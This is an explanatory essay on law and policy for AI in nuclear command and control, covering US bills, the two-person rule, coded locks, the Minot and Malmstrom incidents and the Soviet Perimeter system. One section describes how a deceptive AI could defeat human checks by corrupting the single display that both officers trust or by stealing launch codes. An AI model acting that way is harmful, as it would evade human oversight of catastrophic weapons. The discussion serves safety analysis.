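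By early December, House and Senate negotiators were reconciling their versions. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the negotiators expected to release the final package within days and that Congress has passed an NDAA every year for half a century. Party leaders were also considering attaching the NDAA to a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Until the negotiators publish the text, outsiders cannot know whether the nuclear clause has survived. If Congress does not pass the act before the new Congress begins in January, the clause will die, as the 2023 bill did, and Democrats will have to start again.

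### Five invented systems

To see what these texts would stop, it helps to try them on particular machines. Here are five invented ones:

- A: software that fires nuclear weapons when sensors report nuclear detonations on US soil. Nobody acts after the sensors report.
- B: software that waits for the same reports and then unlocks the weapons, so that a crew can launch them without an order from the president.
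- C: a classifier that labels a missile alarm genuine. Warning officers see the label and brief the president.
- D: a language model that ranks strike options for the president, who then chooses.
- E: a model that picks aim points, meaning the sites that warheads would hit, for a plan that officers approve as a whole.

The verdicts below are interpretations of the wording, since no court or official has ruled on systems like these. "Human check" means the text allows the system if a person reviews its output. The first and third rows are political commitments, not law.

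| Text | A: fires by itself | B: unlocks for a crew | C: judges an alarm | D: ranks options | E: picks aim points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 US policy | Forbidden | Arguable | Human check | Human check | Human check |
| 2023 bill (expired) | Arguable | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| Lima | Forbidden | Arguable | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Section 1638 (enacted) | Against policy | Arguable | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
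| Slotkin bill | Arguable | Arguable | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gillibrand bill | Arguable | Arguable | Human check | Arguable | Forbidden |
| Coons–Reed bill and committee draft | Forbidden | Arguable | Allowed | Arguable | Allowed |

**The automatic launcher (A).** The president's approval of the firing conditions is a poor basis for claiming that a person decided to launch, because the president approved a general rule and cannot take account of the particular case, such as a sensor fault or an accident at a US base. The 2022 policy requires a person to act when the launch happens. The Lima text requires leaders to "maintain" control, which suggests more than exercising it once, and section 1638 calls for a positive human action. The Coons–Reed ban applies most clearly because its definition of autonomy covers automatic action.

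Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills both prohibit the use of "artificial intelligence", but a simple trigger that fires when enough sensors agree may not count as AI. Gillibrand's bill uses a definition from a 2020 statute that covers most machines that make predictions or decisions, so her ban would probably apply to such a trigger.

The 2023 bill might not cover the crudest of the five machines, if planners had fixed its targets years earlier. The software would then choose when to fire but not what to hit, so it might not count as a system that "selects" targets. Lawyers would probably stretch the definition to avoid that result, given the bill's title.

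**The unlocking software (B).** Only the 2023 bill is clear, and it allows this system because a crew has to act before anything launches. Under the other measures, the answer depends on which step counts as the decision. The crew turns the keys, so there is a positive human action and a human in the loop. But the software has replaced both the president, who normally orders a launch, and the Pentagon centre, which normally sends the unlock codes.

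The 2022 policy probably forbids this, since unlocking the weapons is surely "critical" to carrying out a launch and no person does it. Section 1638 is less clear because it protects the way people carry out the president's decisions, and here the president has made none. The Lima sentence does not specify which human must be in control, so control by a crew might be enough. The Slotkin and Gillibrand bills would forbid AI to execute a launch, but lawyers could argue over whether unlocking is part of execution or only preparation for it, and whether the software counts as AI.

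Under the Coons–Reed wording, whether software may unlock weapons for a human crew to fire depends on the crew's instructions. If the crew has real discretion, a person makes the decision, but if its standing orders are to fire whenever the weapons unlock, the software does. To rule out this system, a law would have to forbid software to unlock weapons or to stand in for an order, and none of these texts does that explicitly.

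**The alarm classifier (C)** could lead the president to believe falsely that an attack is under way, yet most of the texts allow it unconditionally. Under all but its loosest reading, the 2022 policy would require an officer to review the classifier's label.

Gillibrand's bill is stricter, if it applies to the classifier. Its definition of high-consequence AI includes any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications, but the defence secretary is required to designate only nuclear targeting and launch, along with some broader categories such as support for lethal targeting. Whether the classifier gets a full review could therefore depend on the secretary. Even with a full review, officers would be entitled to understand the basis for its output only "to the extent technically feasible", which may be limited for machine learning.

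The Coons–Reed bill would have the Pentagon verify AI capabilities before it develops and fields them, which might catch a bad classifier. But the bill's exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and missile-warning software is not a weapon. That exception may be a drafting slip, since read literally it would cancel much of the AI review the bill sets up.

**The option ranker (D)** leaves the choice to the president, so the Lima statement, the 2023 bill, section 1638 and Slotkin's bill all allow it. The 2022 policy also requires a person to be involved in the advice, but a staff officer who reads the ranking before passing it on would probably be enough.

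The Gillibrand bill would probably let AI rank strike options, because it expressly allows AI to make recommendations. But strike options include targets, so putting one option first could count as selecting its targets, which the bill would forbid. Coons and Reed would prohibit the use of AI "for the decision" to launch. Read strictly, that could cover a president who consults a ranking, but the sponsors probably meant something narrower, because the memo that Axios saw refers to AI "making the decision".

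None of these bills would prevent a president from asking an ordinary chatbot what to do. The 2026 bills restrict the defence secretary or the Department of Defense, and the 2023 bill applies only to weapons systems.

**The aim-point model (E).** Gillibrand's proposal would forbid this system even with officers' approval of the overall plan, because the department would still be using AI to select targets. Whether the 2023 bill would forbid it is arguable. The bill's second purpose refers to selecting targets, but the model cannot fire, so it probably is not an autonomous weapons system.

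Section 1638 seems to favour uses of AI such as choosing aim points, since Congress mentioned better planning as a way to reduce collateral damage. Slotkin's ban covers execution and the Coons–Reed ban covers the decision to launch, so neither applies to choosing aim points. The 2022 policy requires a person in the loop, but approving a long list of sites as a single item is a weak form of that. The House bill's requirement to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source would be a better safeguard, if it covers nuclear planning at all.

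### Would a ban tie the president's hands or add nothing?

Critics can object that a statute would add nothing, because the executive branch already has the policy, or that it would limit a president's choices in a nuclear emergency. The first objection has some merit. When lawmakers introduced the 2023 bill, Common Dreams described it as a way to codify the Pentagon's existing position, and the bill itself quotes a national commission's advice to affirm "existing U.S. policy". But the same clause is unlikely to have both faults, because a clause that forbids only what no president would do doesn't limit a president's choices.

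The best answer to the first complaint is that a president can change policy without Congress. Trump began to do this for other weapons on 5 June 2026, when he ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid deployment of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported. The order did not change the rule on nuclear launch. But the directive contains the definition that the 2023 bill relied on, and the bill would have adopted whichever version was in force on the day it became law. Slotkin's bill instead ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the version dated 25 January 2023, so the Pentagon could not loosen the law by rewriting the directive.

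If Congress banned automatic nuclear launch, an order to switch on a system that could do it would be illegal, and officers would have to refuse it. Today such an order would only contradict a policy, which the president could change at any time. Under a ban, Pentagon lawyers could also object much earlier, when someone requested money to build the system. Enforcement would still be difficult because the systems are secret and it is unclear who could sue over a violation. Congress would depend on its defence committees and on officials who report problems to them. A president might also claim that Congress has no power to restrict how the commander-in-chief uses weapons.

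The objection that a ban would constrain the president too much is weak if the ban covers only the decision to launch. Senator Slotkin's office replies that some command decisions are too consequential for machines whatever the merits of AI, and that her bill leaves the launch decision with the president. The president would lose only the option of giving that decision to software. The United States has little need of that option, because its submarines would probably survive a first strike and none of the bills would stop it from pre-delegating authority to human commanders. Even if Congress were too slow to lift the ban in a crisis, that would matter little, because the Pentagon could not build and test a reliable automatic launcher during a crisis either.

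The complaint gets stronger as a ban covers more of warning and planning. Requiring an officer to confirm every judgement a classifier makes could use up some of the few minutes available. Gillibrand's targeting ban might block software that finds aim points with fewer civilians nearby. These drawbacks may be why the committee left the targeting ban out.

But the broader rules are also the ones that address AI that errs or misleads. The committee's clause would put into law a restriction that presidents have little reason to resist, while warning and planning would still depend mainly on the 2022 policy.

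## The two-person rule and the locks on the weapons

A legal ban on automatic launch would restrict the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Nuclear states limit the ability to launch them with keys, safes, coded locks, screened staff and a rule that nobody works alone. The Americans who designed these safeguards worried about rogue officers, thieves and unreliable allies, and did most of this work before there was any concern about AI.

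At first the United States had few physical safeguards on its nuclear weapons. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote on a memo about the next bomb that nobody was to use it on Japan without the president's express authority. Three years later Harry Truman refused to let the armed forces keep the bombs and left them with a civilian agency, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Knight-Boyle notes that the bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. Once the military had to keep large numbers of weapons ready to fire, civilian custody became impractical, and locks and two-person teams replaced it.

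### Two people at every step

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together before anyone can reach, arm or launch a nuclear weapon. It also covers storage and maintenance. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* quotes the Air Force's aim of ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act".

A 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction required both members of a team to pass a reliability screening, complete nuclear safety training, know the requirements of the task, be assigned to it, and be able to spot an incorrect act promptly. The last condition is probably the most important, since someone who can't recognize a wrong step can't stop it. It was a violation for someone alone in a restricted area to have the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touched nothing. The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*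 also allowed people to break the rule in an emergency that threatened lives or a weapon, but exercises did not count as emergencies.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced that instruction, but the core requirement remains. Under the Air Force's *AFI91-111* (2024), at least two authorised people must be present during any operation involving a nuclear weapon. Commanders must also keep the number of people to a minimum, presumably because each extra person could be a thief or saboteur. Specific safety rules can allow exceptions, such as "alert fly", which seems to mean flying an aircraft with its weapons already on board.

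In a missile launch centre, the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time. Two conspiring officers could not launch a squadron's missiles either, because a launch needs votes from two of the squadron's five crews. The voting system also guards against officers refusing to launch. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse a genuine order and the missiles would still launch.

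For decades, protection depended more on the officers in submarines than on those in silos, because a submarine crew that had lost contact with the leadership still had the technical means to fire. The Pentagon removed the last of that ability only in 1997, when it finished fitting a coded control device to its submarine missiles. On bombers, much of the protection comes before take-off, when several crews in turn should check what the aircraft is carrying.

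### Codes held elsewhere

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, quotes a weapons designer who thought bypassing one should be about as hard as removing tonsils from the wrong end. The lock guards against thieves, enemy troops and rogue American officers, but Bellovin says the original motive was to control America's allies. In the early 1960s, many US weapons in Europe were intended for the forces of other NATO countries. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy locks for all the weapons sent to NATO commands, including those for American units.

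The lock stops a crew from launching without an order, and the sealed authenticator card in the crew's safe lets it recognise a forged order. The crew cannot make up either set of codes. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes needed to enable and launch a Minuteman, the only American land-based long-range missile.

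A coded lock is useful only if the crew doesn't already have the code, and people have long disputed whether this was always true of the Minuteman missile. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that until 1977 crews unlocked their missiles with a code of eight zeros. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

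Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 technical manual lists 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches. The launch checklist of that time has no step for entering anything else, and an officer only had to turn a switch. By March 1978 the checklist included a step for dialling in an unlock code that would arrive with the launch order. Blair also quoted the official history of Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile force of the time. It describes a programme to remove the unlock code from the launch centres and so end their "independent launch capability".

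The two sides may partly disagree about the meaning of "code". The Air Force could regard the zeros as the resting position of the switches, while Blair thought that a setting everyone knew and nobody changed was a code in name only. The official history supports Blair on the more important point, that before 1977 the crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles and only people and procedures prevented them from doing so.

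The change was partly meant to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crew members, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap while the other stayed awake. That weakened the two-person rule, but a real lock made up for it. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty for years anyway. This was probably a good exchange, because a code that nobody in the bunker has is a stronger barrier than a tired colleague. But it also set a precedent for replacing a human check with a technical one to save staff, and somebody may one day propose doing the same with AI.

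### The president acts alone

These safeguards apply to everyone except the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule a president's launch order. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command. The people below the president check who is ordering the strike and whether the order is genuine, but none of them has the formal job of judging whether the strike is wise.

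Senior officials have tried to fill the gap informally. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state. Milley asked officers to call him in the last days of Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle doubts that either instruction would have worked, because the officers were not obliged to follow it and Schlesinger or Milley may have been able to do little once they heard. She considers the system very well protected against accidental and unauthorised launches. Preventing a launch based on a misunderstanding, however, depends on whether the people around the president are willing to object.

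Truman's rule was originally meant to prevent nuclear use by keeping the decision away from generals. Its defenders now justify it mainly by speed. A second person with a veto would slow the system, and an enemy could block retaliation by killing or cutting off either person. That is a serious objection when missiles are in the air, though Israel accepts some of this delay and vulnerability, since its prime minister apparently cannot act alone.

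American reformers mostly do not address this case. Dumbacher observes that earlier safeguards aimed to prevent unauthorised launches, while current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. Several of the proposals before Congress would restrict a president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and the Congressional Research Service says that people on both sides agree there would be no time to consult Congress during an attack. So even if the reformers succeed, a president who believes missiles are on the way will still decide alone, at the moment when a false assessment from an AI system could do the most damage.

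### Minot, 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed missiles under one wing. The crews who loaded and flew it thought the missiles were unarmed. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force Failure to Maintain Nuclear Weapons Accountability*, 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake.

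The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traced the mistake to paperwork. Minot was removing the warheads from old cruise missiles and sending the missiles to Barksdale in racks of six. Staff swapped one rack for another in the movement plan but did not update the documents that crews used each day, so the crews went to collect a rack that still held live warheads.

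Four groups should then have checked what was in the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the rack, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew. The Board found that the storage crew did not check properly and that the other three did not follow the procedure either. Some people it interviewed at the bomber bases did not think the instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look.

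The checks had been getting weaker for years, and inspectors had missed all of the changes. The storage crew was supposed to spend about 45 minutes on its inspection before anyone did anything else, but the towing crew now routinely hooked up the trailer at the same time. Staff had once marked racks of unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. Bomber units had also stopped signing for weapons by serial number at each handover, although missile units still did.

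The Air Force relieved three commanders within weeks, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. Officials said the weapons were never unsecured. That may be true in that they stayed on military bases and a military aircraft, but nobody can apply the two-person rule to weapons they do not know are there.

A crew at Barksdale found the warheads. It had no warning that they were coming, but it followed the procedure and checked the missiles, while everyone before it had relied on an assumption. The Board does not credit the crew with better technology or more people.

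### Malmstrom, 2014

The reliability of the people came into question in January 2014, when Air Force investigators looking into illegal drugs found that a missile officer at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had sent test answers to 16 others. Another 17 admitted that they knew about it, and Air Force Global Strike Command quoted the head of the Air Force as saying that none of them had reported it. By March the number of officers who had cheated or kept quiet had grown to 79, according to Jacobson (2014) in *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal*, while PBS reported that at least 82 faced disciplinary action.

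According to the Flathead Beacon, the exams tested how well officers handled emergency war orders, the messages that tell crews which targets to hit and when to launch. Investigators blamed a culture in which commanders expected perfect scores. The final report, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*, found that leaders had tacitly condoned some of the rule-breaking, and that the rule-breaking might never have been discovered without the drug inquiry. The Air Force removed nine commanders and let the head of the missile wing resign.

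The cheating scandal weakens a basic assumption of the two-person rule, that each member of a team will notice and report what the other does wrong. These officers had passed the screening, worked in pairs and still protected one another. Their cheating in a classroom is not evidence that they would have broken the rules in a launch centre. In an earlier case, in July 2008, three members of a Minot missile crew fell asleep while they had classified launch code devices with them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force disciplined all three and sanctioned six other officers.

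### When two people make the same mistake

Minot shows why counting safeguards is misleading. Suppose two people each make a certain error once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same case once in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), which makes a two-person rule look very strong.

If a tenth of each person's errors come from one shared cause, such as a false reading on a screen that both are watching, that cause makes both people wrong together once in 10,000 cases. Their remaining errors are independent and coincide less than once in a million cases. In total, both people are wrong together in about one case in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if all their errors were independent. Engineers call a fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure.

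The table repeats the calculation for different shares and adds a third person whom the shared cause also affects. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody publishes real error rates for nuclear crews.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Two people both wrong | Three people all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
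| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 91,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third person makes a joint failure a thousand times less likely if all errors are independent, but hardly less likely if a tenth of them are shared. Better training doesn't help much either if it reduces only the independent errors. Once more than about one error in a thousand has a common cause, most joint failures come from that cause, and the only effective remedies are to remove it or to give one person a different source of information.

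The four payload checks at Minot gave little more protection than one, because the crews all believed that the missiles were unarmed and all worked on a base where skipping the check had become normal. By the same calculation, four independent crews that each missed a live warhead once in 100 times would all miss it once in 100 million movements, or about once in 270,000 years at one movement a day.

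### What the rule does against an AI

The two-person rule and the locks are strong safeguards against AI where a launch requires a physical act. Software can't turn the two keys in a launch centre. If the circuits won't fire a missile until both keys are turned, an AI system would have to deceive the officers or get into the equipment between the keys and the missile. The 1977 lock adds another barrier, because a program that took over everything inside a launch centre would still lack the unlock code.

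But every other route to a launch needs an equally strong barrier. Knight-Boyle mentions that a Navy command aircraft can launch Minuteman missiles if the underground centres are out of action. The aircraft has people on board too, but the keys in the silos do not protect against a fault or an intrusion on the aircraft. The codes also concentrate the risk, because a lock takes the ability to launch away from hundreds of officers in the field and gives it to whoever generates and stores the codes. A program that stole valid codes could produce an order that every crew would accept. Even five crews checking the message independently would not catch it, because they would all be comparing it with the same codes.

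The two-person rule is weak where both people trust the same display. Two warning officers watching one screen have made only one observation between them, and a second officer who reads the same AI-written summary adds very little. People also tend to accept a machine's output when they should doubt it, which pushes both officers towards the same error. Under the Air Force's old requirement that each team member can spot an incorrect act, two people watching a classifier are not a two-person team if neither can tell when it is wrong.

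The arithmetic also assumes that shared errors happen by chance. An AI system trying to deceive its users would look for the one input everyone relied on, to raise the share above a tenth, so the one-in-a-million figure is meaningless against such a system.

Software can still be useful as a check. A program that compared serial numbers would not have been affected by the tedium of the 45-minute inspection at Minot, and might well have flagged the mismatch between the movement plan and the daily documents. But it would have helped only as long as somebody still looked at the missiles. If the crews had begun to rely on the program instead, the base would have replaced one shared assumption with another. The House bill's non-AI check on targets follows the same logic.

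### Fail-safe reviews

Crews cannot easily see the sources of error they share, because these usually lie further up the system, in a database, a sensor or a supplier's code. Finding them is a job for a fail-safe review, a periodic and independent examination of how a state's nuclear systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised one for the United States that would cover the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, the command and control system and the attack-warning equipment. Little about its findings is public, so outsiders can't tell how closely it looked at AI.

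In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued that every nuclear-armed state needs a new round of fail-safe reviews that covers AI. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it for the Washington non-profit, thinks keeping a human in the loop is important but not sufficient. AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, and she doubts that a leader has meaningful control if the available assessments come from AI or if events move too fast to manage without it.

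Williams also thinks older reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Commercial companies now develop much of the technology outside government control. Their staff generally know little about nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI, so neither group is likely to find the new weaknesses alone.

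Her case is persuasive, but a review describes a system at one moment, and a software update a month later could create a dependence that the reviewers never saw. Reviewing AI every few years would therefore not be enough, and a significant change to a model would have to trigger another review. Governments also have to act on what reviewers tell them. The Defense Science Board complained that the Pentagon had received credible warnings about declining attention to nuclear weapons for at least a decade before the Minot flight and had done little that lasted.

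A review for common causes of failure would look for anything that two safeguards both depend on. For AI, reviewers would check whether the model that filters the satellite data also writes the summary officers would use to question the result, and whether two apparently separate tools come from the same company or were trained on the same data. The reviewers would need access to the whole system, because two officers in a bunker have no way to answer these questions.

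## Automated retaliation and the Soviet Perimeter system

Locks, codes and two-person teams make an unauthorised launch harder, but they leave surviving crews unable to launch if nobody is left to send the order. An enemy could try to exploit this by killing the leaders and cutting their communications before they can respond. Fear of such a decapitating strike is the main reason a state might want a machine to start a nuclear counter-strike, or to enable a human crew to launch one. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter, and some American writers have argued that the United States needs one too.

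### The fear of losing the leadership

Both superpowers had grounds for this fear. Blair (2014) describes declassified American studies that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained. All concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill America's political and military leaders and destroy the means of sending launch orders.

Moscow had less warning time than Washington. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward, so firing on warning alone would have been extremely risky. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, says Soviet planners chose in the late 1960s to ride out an attack and fire back with whatever weapons survived. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought these could still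 destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Any surviving missiles still needed an order to launch. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, later used computer models at a General Staff think tank to study how well the country could retaliate. West Hawaii Today (2012) reported that he concluded the command system was more vulnerable and more important than the rockets and warheads.

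A government can protect its leaders with bunkers and aircraft. If it also wants to be able to retaliate without its leaders, it can choose full automation, automatic unlocking or pre-delegation.

Under full automation, nobody acts after switching the system on, so a wrong reading leads straight to a launch. With automatic unlocking, a human crew still has to fire the weapons. Pre-delegation needs no machine. British prime ministers do something similar when they write sealed letters to missile submarine commanders, who open them only if they conclude that their government is gone.

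Blair says that the United States pre-delegated launch authority down to mid-ranking generals and admirals. Soviet leaders refused to do the same because it went against their political culture of control from the top. Instead, they dug deep bunkers and built Perimeter. In most accounts, Perimeter also gives an officer below the leadership the authority to launch, but only after a machine has indicated that the leaders are out of contact. Otherwise nobody outside the leadership holds that authority, which may be why the system appealed to people who distrusted their generals.

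### How Perimeter works

Writers use the name in two ways. Podvig applies it to the rockets that carry the launch order, while most others also mean the sensors and the bunker crew that come before the rockets. Podvig describes the whole process roughly as follows:

1. In peacetime the launch system is physically unable to carry out an order.
2. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff's command centre sets up a conference call, probably between the president (in Soviet times the general secretary), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command", which opens the channels that a launch order would use. They can do this on fairly weak evidence because it does not launch anything.
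3. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Leaders who are still alive can then order a launch or decide against one. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have treated even a single explosion as an accident.
4. The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to give the order itself. It may do so only after confirming nuclear explosions and establishing that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are lost.
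5. Command rockets take off and transmit the order directly to individual silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that Perimeter's sensors measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. Yarynich described the system's checks to *Wired*. If the sensors detected an explosion but the line to the General Staff still worked, the system would wait between 15 minutes and an hour. If it received no further signs of attack, it would treat the leaders as alive and shut itself down. If the line was dead, it would immediately pass launch authority to whoever was on duty in the bunker.

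These rules are weak because one event could satisfy several of them. Suppose leaders had sent the preliminary command during a crisis, and then an accident, a terrorist attack or a mistaken missile launch caused a single nuclear explosion in Moscow. The explosion could both set off the sensors and cut the line to the General Staff, so two apparently separate checks would fail from the same cause. Outsiders do not know how many explosions the system requires or how far apart they must be.

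Test flights of the command rocket began in 1979, and Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985.

### How much the designers left to people

David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, describes a globe-shaped bunker deep underground with three duty officers inside. Once the leader had switched the system on and the Kremlin had gone silent, they would decide whether to fire the command rockets. Hoffman says Soviet planners also drew up a fully automatic version and concluded that it was crazy.

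In 1993 Blair gave a more alarming account, telling *The New York Times* that military officials would switch the system on, that it would signal the command rockets by itself, and that many Russian missiles could then fire automatically. By 2007 he called it "semi-automatic".

Former Soviet officials also contradicted one another when BDM, an American defence contractor, interviewed them in the early 1990s:

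- Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that Russia had a system, for use only in a crisis, that would launch all its missiles automatically even if every command centre was destroyed.
- Vitaly Katayev, who had advised the Communist Party's leadership on weapons, said the system was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s but not completely automatic.
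- Andrian Danilevich, a former adviser to the chief of the General Staff, said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous.
- Viktor Surikov, from a leading missile research institute, said engineers had designed an automatic system but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had turned it down, on Korobushin's own advice.

Soviet documents cited by Podvig show that officials in the 1980s discussed a mode in which the reserve post would launch automatically. They would have activated it only in a "threatening period", and would have warned the adversary that it was on. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. Officials' accounts of Perimeter may therefore conflict because some described this proposal and others described the system that the Soviet Union built.

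Perimeter probably always included a crew of some kind. Yarynich, who worked on the system, and Podvig, who draws on documents, both describe people taking the last step. Neither establishes how free the crew was to refuse. Podvig says the degree of autonomy at the reserve post is unknown, though he thinks somebody would still have had to assess the situation as a whole. If the crew had orders to fire whenever the launch conditions were met, they contributed little judgement of their own.

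Yarynich thought the system helped prevent hasty decisions. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning turned out to be true and he was killed. Without it, he might feel that he had to launch at once or lose the chance. This is a reasonable argument for a system that stays off most of the time. It also explains why the Soviet Union could find Perimeter useful while keeping it secret, since the system could reassure Soviet leaders even if the United States didn't know about it. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on AI, quotes a former rocket forces colonel who liked the system because it removed "unique responsibility" from high-ranking politicians. A leader might well find that a relief, but it also means that nobody in particular is responsible for the launch.

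### What outsiders know about it now

Russia appears to have kept Perimeter. Sergei Karakayev, who commanded the strategic missile forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that it was operational. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, warned in 2018 that it might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which suggests he still regarded it as part of Russia's defences. By most accounts it is normally switched off.

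Perimeter's command post may be under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* says that parts of the site are believed to lie beneath about 1,000 feet of granite. In November 2020 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had nearly finished another protected command post, but it is unclear whether that post is connected with Perimeter. Press reports of the announcement disagreed on how automated Perimeter is. The War Zone called it semi-automated, while The Moscow Times (2020) said it would trigger missile launches automatically.

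Russian politicians have also started to invoke Perimeter in threats. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, mentioned the "Dead Hand", as the system is known, in an online argument with Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to reposition in response. Medvedev did not command the system, and his post does not show that anyone had switched it on. But the episode suggests that Perimeter can work as a threat even when the other side knows almost nothing about its condition.

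### American counterparts

The United States also planned to send launch orders by rocket. From the 1960s until 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System used Minuteman missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. A person had to record a valid order on the transmitter and fire the missile, which would then broadcast the order to American forces. The bomber, submarine and missile crews who heard it still had to authenticate it and act. The Soviet command rockets could transmit launch orders directly to the silos, so the bunker crew may have been the last people involved.

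The other American answer was to keep commanders in the air. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command always had a command aircraft flying with a general on board, in case an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Secret presidential instructions determined whether that general could have ordered a launch if everyone above him was dead. The Navy aircraft that can launch Minuteman missiles today continues this approach, which is meant to keep a qualified person alive if the leadership is killed. It is expensive, and an enemy could still shoot the aircraft down, but no sensor reading can launch a missile by itself.

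ChinaTalk, summarizing its discussion with two former US officials, draws a similar contrast, saying that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. American submarines at sea give Washington more reason to wait than Moscow has had. But if Podvig is right that a few surviving launchers were enough for Soviet purposes, Russia needs only a reliable way to send the order, and people can still decide whether to send it.

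### The case for a machine that cannot back down

A state that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by destroying the attacker's cities, so an enemy might gamble that the surviving leaders would hesitate to retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to the theory of deterrence. He argued that a threat that would be irrational to carry out can still work if the person making it gives up some control over whether it happens. One of his examples is two mountaineers tied together. If one threatens to jump, the threat is hard to believe, but he can make a fatal slip more likely by moving closer to the edge, and his partner may then give in.

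Strategists often compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. The RAND strategist Herman Kahn, who made this image famous, noted that this fails if the other driver is not looking. Kahn also invented the "Doomsday Machine", a device that would destroy the world automatically if an enemy attacked. He thought it would be a frightening and very credible threat, but rejected it because nobody could control it.

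Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a milder version of the idea in a 2019 article for the website War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave American leaders too little time to respond to a first strike. They called for "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*).

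An automated retaliation system is supposed to deter a first strike by making retaliation more likely. Suppose an attacker would gain 30 units from a successful first strike and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If the chance of retaliation is *p*, the attacker's expected gain is 30 − 100*p*. At a 20% chance, this is +10, so a rational attacker would strike. If automation raised the chance to 95%, the expected gain would be −65, and a rational attacker would not strike.

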